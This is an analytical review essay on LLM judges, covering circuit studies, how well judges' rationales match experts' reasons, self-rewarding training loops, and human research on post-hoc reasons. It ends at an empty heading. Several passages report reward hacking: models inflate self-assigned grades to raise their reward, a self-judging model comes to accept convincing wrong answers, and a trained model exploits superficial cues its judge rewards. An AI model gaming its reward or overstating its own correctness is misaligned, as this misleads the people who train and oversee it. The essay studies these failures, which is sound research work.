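In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce its judgments. They had five open models (from Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 27 billion parameters) rate grammar, logical consistency, similarity of meaning, the helpfulness of responses and the positivity of reviews, each from 1 to 5. They paired texts that deserved opposite ratings and estimated which connections in the network accounted for the difference in ratings. In Gemma-3-12B, a single task involved about 1.46 million candidate connections. Yet in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference.

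They then repeated the process with a yes-or-no question about the same texts. Some components, mostly in the middle and later layers, appeared in both cases. The researchers call this shared part the Latent Evaluator. Disabling its connections made judgment collapse. To check that the part was specific to judging, they tested factual knowledge. Removing it from Qwen2.5-7B cut accuracy on medical questions from 78% to 48%, but removing random parts of the same size cut it to 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, however, accuracy fell to 18%, against 56% with random removals, so its judging seems to use some of the same components as its factual knowledge.

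This comparison used a different intervention for each kind of test. For the knowledge tests, the researchers set the components' outputs to zero. For the judgment tests, the paper's appendix describes replacing the signals with those from a text of the opposite quality, which disrupts a judgment more directly. The evidence for a shared evaluator is still good, because it also includes the overlap between tasks and the steering experiments, in which a direction computed from grammar ratings could raise ratings of logical consistency in all five models.

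Feldhus and colleagues argue that a model's verdict can change with the format because later components convert the shared evaluator's output into words unreliably, even though the evaluation itself stays the same. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated two descriptions of the same scene 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. To test their explanation, the researchers copied the evaluator's activations from a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would otherwise have produced a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B this flipped at least 99% of verdicts on four of the five tasks. In most other combinations of model and task it flipped fewer than half, and in Gemma-3-27B it flipped under 1% on logical consistency. They attribute these failures to the later components too, but accept that the evaluator's signal might itself differ between formats.

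In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced how ratings form inside Themis and Prometheus, two 32-layer models trained specifically as judges. They used GPT-4o to plant one error in a summary, such as a wrong name or a misspelling, and kept the pairs of clean and flawed summaries in which the error changed the judge's rating. They then ran the judge on the flawed summary while restoring activations from the clean one, a few at a time, to find where the rating recovered.

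The rating emerged in two stages. Layers below about 15 detected the error and passed the result to the last position in the prompt. Later layers turned that result into a rating, which became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The general model from which Themis was built showed much of the same structure, with the rating readable at layer 28, so training it as a judge mostly refined a structure it already had.

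In both studies, the judges wrote no reasons before scoring. Feldhus and colleagues ended their prompts with "Rating:" or an equivalent cue for the verdict. Vasava and Jiang told Themis to output only the number and told Prometheus not to write any feedback or explanation. Prometheus needed five worked examples before it reliably put the number first.

These results show that a judge can score an answer without writing a rationale, and roughly how, but not that it computes the score the same way after writing one. A rating that forms at layer 26 forms late in the computation of a single token, but this doesn't indicate whether the model settled on it early or late in a paragraph. When a rationale is present, the same layers could be drawing on the answer, the rationale or both.

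Vasava and Jiang's method could separate these sources. A researcher could let the judge write reasons about a flawed summary, then restore the clean activations only at the summary's tokens in one test and only at the rationale's tokens in another. In the first test, the researcher would have to hold the rationale's activations fixed, since they also depend on the summary. If the score recovered mainly in the second test, the judge was relying on what it had written.

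### Two rankings in one model

All of this assumes that a model has one ranking, but a self-rewarding model has at least two, which Zhou and colleagues compared. The written ranking comes from prompting the model to judge answers. The original procedure averages the model's scores, while Zhou and colleagues' version uses the probability that the model gives to the marker for one of two answers.

The implicit ranking needs no judging prompt. It uses the same expression as the DPO loss, with $\rho$ again standing for an answer's current probability divided by its probability under a reference model:

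$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_1 - \log \rho_2]\big)$$

Suppose training has made the first answer three times as likely and the second twice as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the result is $\sigma(0.1 \times 0.405) \approx 0.51$, a slight preference for the first answer. The model might still be far more likely to write the second answer if it was much more probable before training. The implicit ranking can also change if the researcher picks a different reference model.

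As noted earlier, the two rankings disagreed on about half of all pairs. It would be easy to picture a model that says one thing and wants another, but there is a duller explanation. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same kind of model on RewardBench, its written judgments were right only about 50% of the time. If the written judge is right with probability $a$, the implicit preference is right with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

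$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

When $a = 0.5$, this equals 0.5 whatever $b$ is. A judge that is close to guessing will disagree with any other ranking about half the time, so the judge's poor accuracy could account for the whole disagreement. It may have been more or less accurate in the loop, because RewardBench pairs differ from pairs of the model's own answers. A stronger version of the model judged correctly about 60% of the time.

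Training on the implicit preferences worked better in this case. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of the weaker model on its written judgments and another on its implicit preferences. Both copies started with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.7% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. After three rounds, the copy trained on written judgments was at 10.7%, and the copy trained on implicit preferences was at 14.2%.

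The claim that reasons drive "the model's" ranking is therefore ambiguous, because the model has two rankings. A rationale can directly drive the written scores, but the implicit preference is calculated only from the probabilities of the answers, so reasons can affect it only through training. Agreement between the two rankings would not be a sign that reasons had shaped both. Zhou and colleagues' penalty for inconsistency raised the agreement considerably, although their judge wrote no reasons.

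## Comparing judges' reasons with experts' reasons, and what training does to them

Researchers can compare a judge's rationale with an expert's reasons for the same verdict without access to the model's activations. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with generative reward models, which write an assessment and then a verdict that is used to train another model. They mainly studied the quality of the reasons, but some also trained judges with different rewards. How the reasons and verdicts changed during that training is better evidence about whether one depends on the other.

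### Turning experts' explanations into a checklist

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two answers and explain their preference. They sampled 250 comparisons each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 then split the explanations into "atomic" reasons, which are single, specific points checkable against the answers. It dropped vague remarks, merged duplicates and kept only criticisms. Each comparison in the final set has three to seven reasons, 4.4 on average.

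A judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares the two lists and gives each pairing of an expert reason $i$ with a judge reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Each reason can count only once, so a broad remark such as "B is more accurate" can't earn credit for several separate errors. The best possible matching $\pi$ gives the total $S$ for one comparison. Rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' reasons that the judge recovers over $N$ comparisons, where $n_k$ is the number of expert reasons in comparison $k$:

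$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{RC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

In one comparison, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a limit of 100. The expert preferred answer B and gave four reasons: A never names the product, A uses hashtags, A's ads run over 100 characters, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose B. o3 gave three of the four reasons, missing only the hashtags, and scored 0.75. o3-mini wrote that B has the heading "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji and labels its options clearly. It scored 0, because it had relied on B's heading instead of checking the length of either answer. (The score also depends on how GPT-5 divided up the explanation. Without their hashtags, all of A's ads fit the limit, so two of the four reasons are arguably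 one.)

Of the 19 models tested, the best reached a rationale consistency of about 0.4. o3-mini and o3 were similarly accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and nothing in their data suggests pretense.

A score of 0.4 is better than it sounds, because a judge that lists five reasons can't match all seven on the longest checklists, and experts don't fully match each other either. In a comparison about a rumor that Margaret Thatcher hypnotized her ministers, two of the three evaluators objected to an unsupported claim in the losing answer. Only one of those two also objected to an irrelevant passage about metaphors, and the third evaluator complained that the answer hadn't corrected a wrong name. None of the three would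 have scored perfectly against the combined list. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, since replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often a judge's rationale misses the point when its verdict is right. They call this spurious correctness:

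$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\text{right verdicts whose rationale misses the reference reasons}}{\text{all right verdicts}}$$

On HelpSteer3, the rate ranged from 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro to 59.0% for RRM-32B, a model trained specifically as a judge.

Gemini's figure is hard to trust because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and graded the match. For HelpSteer3, it wrote them by combining the comments of three human reviewers. Two other benchmarks have no comments, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini which answer had won and asked it to explain why. Those reasons are therefore post hoc rationalizations, although they may still be good ones. Gemini's grades agreed well with people's in a check on 53 rationales, but Qwen3-14B had written all of them, so the check couldn't test whether Gemini favors reasoning like its own.

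Lai and colleagues also report that models that think before answering have lower rates. This holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2, which had a rate of 29.5% in thinking mode and 24.9% in chat mode. Its thinking mode did worse on the other two benchmarks too.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, attribute the problem to the form of the task. A judge that picks one of two answers at random will be right half the time, whereas it is difficult to solve a math problem correctly by accident. They found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. On math problems, flawed solutions rarely led to correct answers.

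A rough calculation shows how far guessing could account for this. Suppose a judge finds sound reasons in a share $p$ of comparisons and always gets those right, and tosses a coin in the rest. Its accuracy is $p + (1-p)/2 = (1+p)/2$, and the share of its right verdicts that come from the coin is

$$f = \frac{(1-p)/2}{(1+p)/2} = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Rearranging gives an accuracy of $1/(1+f)$, which is 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with $f = 0.26$, and 75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their reported accuracies on HelpSteer3 were 82% and 80%, close to what guessing predicts but a little higher. Some of their correct verdicts with flawed critiques probably came from a real difference that the critique left out, or from a cue, such as length, that happened to correlate with quality.

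The quality of a judge's reasons seems to matter when the judge trains another model. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but their spurious correctness was 59% and 40%. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. Both copies earned steadily higher rewards, but on outside tests the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Lai and colleagues think this copy learned to exploit superficial features that its judge rewarded.

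This explanation is plausible, though the two judges also differ in size and training. Across a handful of judges, the trained model's performance correlated at 0.95 with how often the judge got both the verdict and the reasons right on HelpSteer3, but at only 0.37 with how often it got the verdict right. These figures are rough because there were so few judges, and several were versions of the same model. If they hold up, a judge's rationale is useful evidence about the cues it relies on, even if the rationale has no effect on its verdicts.

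### Why matching an expert isn't enough

A judge can give good reasons for a verdict it reached another way. o3's three matching reasons show that it had detected three real faults by the time it wrote them down, but it may still have chosen B for its tidy layout. A model could produce such a list just by learning what experts usually say about bad ads.

A judge can also base its verdict on poor reasons and state them openly, like the earlier judge that deducted points for a missing greeting. o3-mini may have chosen B because of the heading "Under 100 Characters". If so, its rationale was completely accurate about what produced the verdict, even though it scored 0 out of 4. Someone could test this by deleting the heading from B and checking whether o3-mini still preferred B, then adding the heading back to the rationale alone.

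So rationale consistency and spurious correctness measure the quality of reasons, not whether the verdict depends on them.

### Training on verdicts, on reasons and on both

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models as judges, with 14 and 30 billion parameters. With outcome-only training, the reward was 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. With the combined reward, they multiplied that number by a score for the reasons:

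$$\text{reward} = \text{verdict} \times \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of expert reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. The reward is higher when the matching reasons come earlier. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first, second and fifth reasons match. With the right verdict, the reward is $(1 + 1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.65$. If the third, fourth and fifth match instead, it is $(0.33 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4 \approx 0.36$. With the wrong verdict, it is 0 in both cases.

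| | Before training | Rewarding verdicts | Rewarding verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 18% | 62% | under 0.1% |

During training, both methods earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts, even though the outcome-only judge's reasons deteriorated. That judge therefore didn't need expert-like reasons to pick the winner on the training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues infer from the one-sided praise that the judge often decides first and then praises its choice, but the figures don't establish this. A paragraph that only praises answer B makes a verdict for B almost certain, so the verdict may depend on the written reasons as much as before. The judge may now make its decision when it chooses which answer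 to praise.

Two other studies found similar changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a judge trained only on outcomes used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques and relied heavily on words like "comprehensive" and "clear". A judge also rewarded for matching human critiques used 4,436, including "unusable" and "incorrect". Lai and colleagues found that outcome-only training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Such training doesn't always make a judge's reasons worse, though, since Qwen3-8B's spurious correctness fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

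On harder benchmarks, the combined reward also led to better verdicts. The 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.9% with it and 76.8% with outcome-only training. This suggests that better reasons produce better verdicts, but training a model to find specific faults could also improve the assessment it makes while reading the answers, which could feed directly into the verdict. One test would be to ask both trained judges for a verdict with no rationale. If the gap remained, the written reasons wouldn't be responsible for it.

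Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the judge started to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. They mention this only briefly, without figures, but it is the most direct evidence in the paper on whether verdicts depend on reasons. In that model the reasons didn't control the verdict, and nothing in its training had rewarded a connection between the two. The combined reward doesn't quite reward a connection either. It rewards good reasons and a correct verdict in the same output, and a model could produce both from one internal assessment without using the reasons to reach the verdict.

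*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) rewards rationales that support their verdicts, but doesn't compare them with experts' reasons. For general requests, its method gives correctness a weight of 0.30, following instructions 0.30, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale establishes that A is more correct and B is clearer, and doesn't mention the other two criteria. In the worst case for A, B wins both of those, and A's total is $0.30 - 0.15 - 0.30 - 0.25 = -0.40$. Because the total is negative, the stated reasons don't justify choosing A. The check can catch a judge whose conclusion doesn't follow from its reasons, but a judge that had picked A in advance could still pass by covering more criteria.

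Sun and colleagues also made small edits to 1,000 pairs of answers so that an important fact about one answer changed, then checked whether the judge's new rationale reflected the change. Their training raised the share of rationales that did from 65% to 89% for a Llama judge and from 87% to 93% for a Qwen judge. This shows that the rationales depend on the answers, but it doesn't test the link between rationale and verdict. Sun and colleagues accept that their tests don't establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

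### Rewarding answers without rewarding the reasoning

The best evidence on how outcome-only training affects dependence comes from puzzles. Yu and colleagues, who cut a model's reasoning off at successive points, turned the results into a single measure of causal importance. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer when it has to answer after the first $k$ tokens of its reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

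$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and increases as they differ more. If the answer is as likely after three words as at the end, the measure is close to 0.

After training that rewarded only correct answers, the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. It generally rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues then trained other copies of the model to answer immediately. These copies did about as well as the ones that reasoned on tasks where the reasoning had become both causally unimportant and uninformative to an outside reader. On the remaining tasks, the copies that reasoned did 18 points better. Rewarding only correct answers therefore seems to preserve the model's dependence on its reasoning when the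 task requires it, and to let that dependence weaken when the model can manage without it.

None of these tasks involved judging answers. But the experiments inside direct-scoring judges showed that judges can score answers without writing anything. Everyday comparisons are therefore probably among the tasks where dependence on written reasoning fades, though checking math or code may not be.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to prevent the decline. One was to fine-tune the model, before the reward training, on 64 explanations written by o3-mini. On eight of the worst tasks, causal importance then ended at around 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations. The other was to reward causal importance as well, which raised it without lowering accuracy. A developer could do the same for a judge's rationales. But the model could earn this reward by answering badly whenever someone cuts it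 short, so a separate test, such as swapping rationales, would still be necessary.

### When a model's own grade is its reward

All of these training methods compare the judge's verdict with an outside label. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do arithmetic, classify film reviews, and write one-sentence summaries. In one condition, they removed the outside label, and the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In a second, the model also graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it gave no grade.

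Inflation here means the average grade minus average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade had no effect. The models' average reward approached 1 while accuracy stayed around 0.05. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was only about 0.20.

Much of the 0.55 may come from how accuracy was measured. For summaries, the measure was word overlap with a reference, so a good summary in different words scores low, and even a fair grade for it can look inflated. The 0.37 difference between the two conditions is a better estimate of the effect of making the grade the reward. The models were small and the training runs short, but the mechanism is simple. Training adjusted the probability of the grade as well as the answer, so the easiest way to increase the reward was to write "1" more often.

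Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a setup much closer to the self-rewarding loop. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems, judged each of its answers as correct or incorrect, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The answer format left no room for intermediate steps, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

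The wrong answers themselves had become more convincing, so a more lenient judge wasn't the only cause. When Zhou had the original, untrained judge assess the answers, its acceptance rate for wrong ones still rose from 65% to 89%, and judges from other model families also accepted more of them. When the reward was instead a match with the correct answer, the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly.

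If $a$ is the model's accuracy, the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = (1 - a) \times \text{wrong answers accepted} - a \times \text{right answers rejected}$$

where the last factor in each term is a rate. With $a = 0.2$, 91% of wrong answers accepted and 3.5% of right ones rejected, the gap is $0.8 \times 0.91 - 0.2 \times 0.035 \approx 0.72$. It can never exceed $1 - a$, so a model that is usually right has little room for this kind of failure. When the model could write out its working, its accuracy was between 76% and 88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

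Zhou also tried to fix the judge by changing what it had to write. Asking it to recompute the solution didn't help, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. The same model could solve about 93% of those problems itself, so it would have accepted at most 7% if it had solved them independently and compared the results. Either the judge skewed its written solution toward the answer it was looking at, or it ignored that solution. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. In that setup, the judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own, so its earlier work determines the verdict by rule. There is no comparable rule for judging an essay or a piece of advice.

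### Which of these pressures exist in the self-judging loop

In the original procedure, no outside label corrects a score once the loop has started.

But DPO trains the model only on the answers, so nothing rewards it for a high score or a particular kind of rationale either. Training therefore doesn't directly push the model to inflate grades or write one-sided praise.

Training on answers introduces the pressure that Zhou found. It makes answers that the judge scores highly more likely, whatever earned them the score, so a wrong answer that looks right counts as a success. If the rationales drive the scores, the model learns to write answers that attract favorable rationales. If something else drives the scores, the model learns to write answers that satisfy that instead, and the rationales may not reveal what it is.

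This training changes the judge used in the next round. Its reasons could get worse without anything to correct them, but they could also improve. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of text and images on its own judgments. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the reasoning from later rounds was rated better in 11 and the reasoning from early rounds in 2. The comparison assessed only the quality of the reasoning, not whether it drove the judgments.

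Self-judging can improve a model's answers even when the judge's reasons are poor. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using its original version as the judge, and that judge had a spurious correctness of 46% on HelpSteer3. The trained model's average on eight benchmarks still rose from 53.9 to 58.1, although it lost ground on some math and coding tests. The judge stayed fixed and compared each answer with one from another model, which made this setup safer than the full loop. In Yuan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 preferred the self-judging model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time before DPO and 20.4% after two rounds, but the model did not improve in mathematics and logical reasoning.

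Yuan and colleagues had one outside check during training. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and used Claude 2's comparisons of the copies' answers to decide when to stop. This could end a run that was going badly, but it couldn't correct an individual score. It is also weak protection against convincing errors, since the wrong answers in Zhou's study also fooled judges from other model families.

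*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds a step to the original loop in which the model picks the better of its own judgments and trains on their text. It must therefore recognize a sound rationale without an expert's reasons for comparison. When Wang, Wang and colleagues asked models to do this for 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 27%. With human critiques for comparison, their accuracy rose to 92% and 73%. A self-judging model that makes similar mistakes would train itself to write rationales that merely look sound.

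## How far people's stated reasons drive their own preferences

People also give plausible reasons that may have had nothing to do with what they chose. Three well-known lines of research suggest that people often form a preference first and find reasons for it afterwards. In a fourth, having to state their reasons first changed what people preferred.

### Choosing between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passersby looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. They explained their choices by qualities of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly about position,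 nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Another of their studies is closer to grading. Participants watched an interview with a college teacher, who was warm in one version and cold in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most people who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said the traits had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike of him had made the traits irritating. A judge with an additive rubric could make the same mistake. Its overall impression of an answer might determine the points it awards for relevance and clarity, so that they add up to a total matching that impression.

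Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their judgments by asking what would plausibly cause such a judgment. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with an application for a counseling job. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the application predicted the effects from a short description of the details. The table shows how well the readers' reports correlated with the true effects and with the observers' predictions.

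| Rating | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what ought to matter. Observers were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

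These "true effects" are differences between group averages, which is a serious limitation. Even if the coffee lowered the average rating, a reader who says it didn't affect her rating could be right. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, make a deeper objection, which they credit to earlier critics. People usually look at the stockings from left to right and compare each pair with the one before. If they switch whenever the new pair seems no worse, they will end up choosing a pair on the right, even though they compared the pairs only on quality.

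A weaker rule would also work. Suppose that each comparison between the current favorite and the next pair is a coin toss. The first pair has to win three tosses and the last pair only one:

$$P(\text{first}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{8}, \qquad P(\text{last}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

That is a ratio of four to one, close to what Nisbett and Wilson found, and it requires no preference for the right-hand side. The experiment doesn't show whether people chose this way. Anyone who did would be correct to say that they chose the pair that seemed better, but that was a poor reason because the stockings were identical. A planted label can affect a language model judge similarly, by changing which flaws it detects and writes down.

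Newell and Shanks also say there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they review. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that the strength of such evidence depends on how well awareness is measured, but reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. They add that, given how the mind is organized, people probably can't report some of what affects their behavior.

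### Defending a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

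The researchers excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. People noticed 13% of these at once, and at most 26% if we include those they claimed to have noticed when questioned later. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have spotted such a swap.

When the face people had chosen was swapped for the one they had rejected, their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as for faces they had really chosen. Some people cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so that feature can't have led to their choice. Others praised a smile while looking at a solemn face, so they seem to have been giving their reason for the original choice.

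Hall and colleagues (2010) found the same effect with the taste of jam and the smell of tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

Johansson and colleagues mention, as a "radical reading" of their results, that people may invent their explanations for ordinary choices too. The similarity between the two kinds of explanation doesn't establish this, because true and invented explanations can sound alike. Participants may also have forgotten which face they picked, in which case the experiment reveals more about their memory than about their insight into their reasons. It does show that confidence and detail are poor evidence that an explanation is true, which is worth remembering when reading a model's fluent rationale.

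### Moral arguments that come after the verdict

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) applies a similar idea to morality. In its social intuitionist model, a quick, automatic intuition usually produces the moral judgment, and the person then constructs an argument for it. The paper builds this theory from a review of other research, so it has no single experiment comparable to the stocking or face studies.

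Haidt's best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention the danger of inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest the pair will suffer emotionally, although the story rules that out. Many end up saying they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. They keep their judgment after losing these arguments, which suggests that the arguments didn't produce it.

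The example isn't decisive, because people may not believe that such an act could be harmless, even if the story says it was. They may also have a good reason that they can't put into words, such as that a strict rule against incest is worth keeping even if one violation does no harm.

Haidt accepts that one person's argument can prompt a new intuition in someone else, and that private reflection can occasionally change a judgment. Fine (2006), in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It*, thinks that reasoning has a larger role. It can interrupt an automatic judgment, and an intuition may be the product of earlier reasoning that has become automatic. Someone who gave up meat after months of thought may now refuse a steak instantly, and an experimenter who looked only at the moment of refusal would conclude that reasons played no part. A model's implicit preferences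 could also be the product of earlier reasoning.

### When people list their reasons first

The clearest human case of reasons changing a preference comes from a study of strawberry jam. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 college students rated jams that experts had already rated. The students tasted five jams, and before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote down why they had chosen their university major (Newell and Shanks, *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, MIT Press Reader).

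The control group's jam ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55, compared with only 0.11 for the students who had analyzed the jams. Both groups wrote reasons for something, so the act of writing can't explain the difference. A test on a language model judge could copy this control by having the judge write about an unrelated choice before it gives a score.

Wilson and Schooler suggest that analyzing reasons draws people's attention to the wrong criteria. A student can easily write that a jam is chunky or tart, even if those features had little to do with how much they enjoyed it. Once the student has written them down, they count for more. Among the students who analyzed the jams, the liking expressed in their reasons closely matched their ratings. This suggests that the ratings depended on the reasons, though the students may just have wanted to look consistent. Both the shoppers and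 these students could have known their reasons well and still chosen badly.

In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Evaluating many attributes can make people distinguish less between the options. A rubric might have a similar effect on a judge, although the additive rubric in the original self-rewarding work outperformed the older prompt.

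Newell and Shanks have several doubts about the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have forgotten how the first ones tasted and relied on features that were easy to remember. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons after each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but five students are too few to settle the matter. Ordinary tasters may also lack the vocabulary that experts use to describe flavor.

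It's also debatable whether students should agree with experts about what they like, since a student who prefers the experts' least favorite jam hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a preference formed after thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. They avoided using experts as the standard by letting people choose a poster to take home. People who had first analyzed their reasons chose different kinds of posters from the control group and were less satisfied with them three weeks later. This is better evidence of harm because the standard was the person's own later opinion.

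Some language model judges, too, ranked answers less accurately when they wrote their reasons first.

### When people know why they chose

More recent work is more favorable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a movie's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models of decision-making to the choices.

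The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. A group of 147 decision scientists and others in the field had predicted only 0.44 for homes. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which made their task easy, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 among the other participants.

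Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, who saw another person's choices and earned money for working out the weights. The choosers did better than the observers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so they passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. The choosers were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their overall method, compared with 17% by chance.

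The conditions favored accurate reports, because the attributes were on the screen and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to report accurately when the real causes were noticeable and plausible, although they thought observers would do equally well. The attributes did not include anything like the position of a pair of stockings, so people could know exactly how much they cared about kitchens and still fail to notice any effect of which home was on the left.

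A report can also be accurate without having caused the choices it describes. These participants described their weights after making all 100 choices, so the descriptions couldn't have affected the choices. Similarly, a judge's explanation can't affect a score it has already given.

### Why rationalizing might be useful

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020) that inventing reasons for an action after the fact can improve later decisions. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms, which often contain useful information that the person has never put into words. Asking what beliefs and desires would make the action sensible can bring out that information. A cook who always rests pancake batter out of habit might explain that resting improves the texture. That isn't why the cook did it, but it may be true of batter, and the cook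 can now apply it to a new recipe.

Inventing a reason for a past action helps only if the action was sensible and the person uses the reason later. Johansson and colleagues mention an unpublished follow-up in which swapping people's choices shifted their later preferences. A choice swapped by a card trick carries no useful information, so the process that preserves a useful habit can also preserve a mistake.

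The original self-rewarding loop discards its rationales, so this benefit hardly applies to it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trains the model on them, so a reason the model made up in one round could influence its scores in the next. Whether that helps depends on how good the score that prompted the reason was.

### What the comparison with models can support

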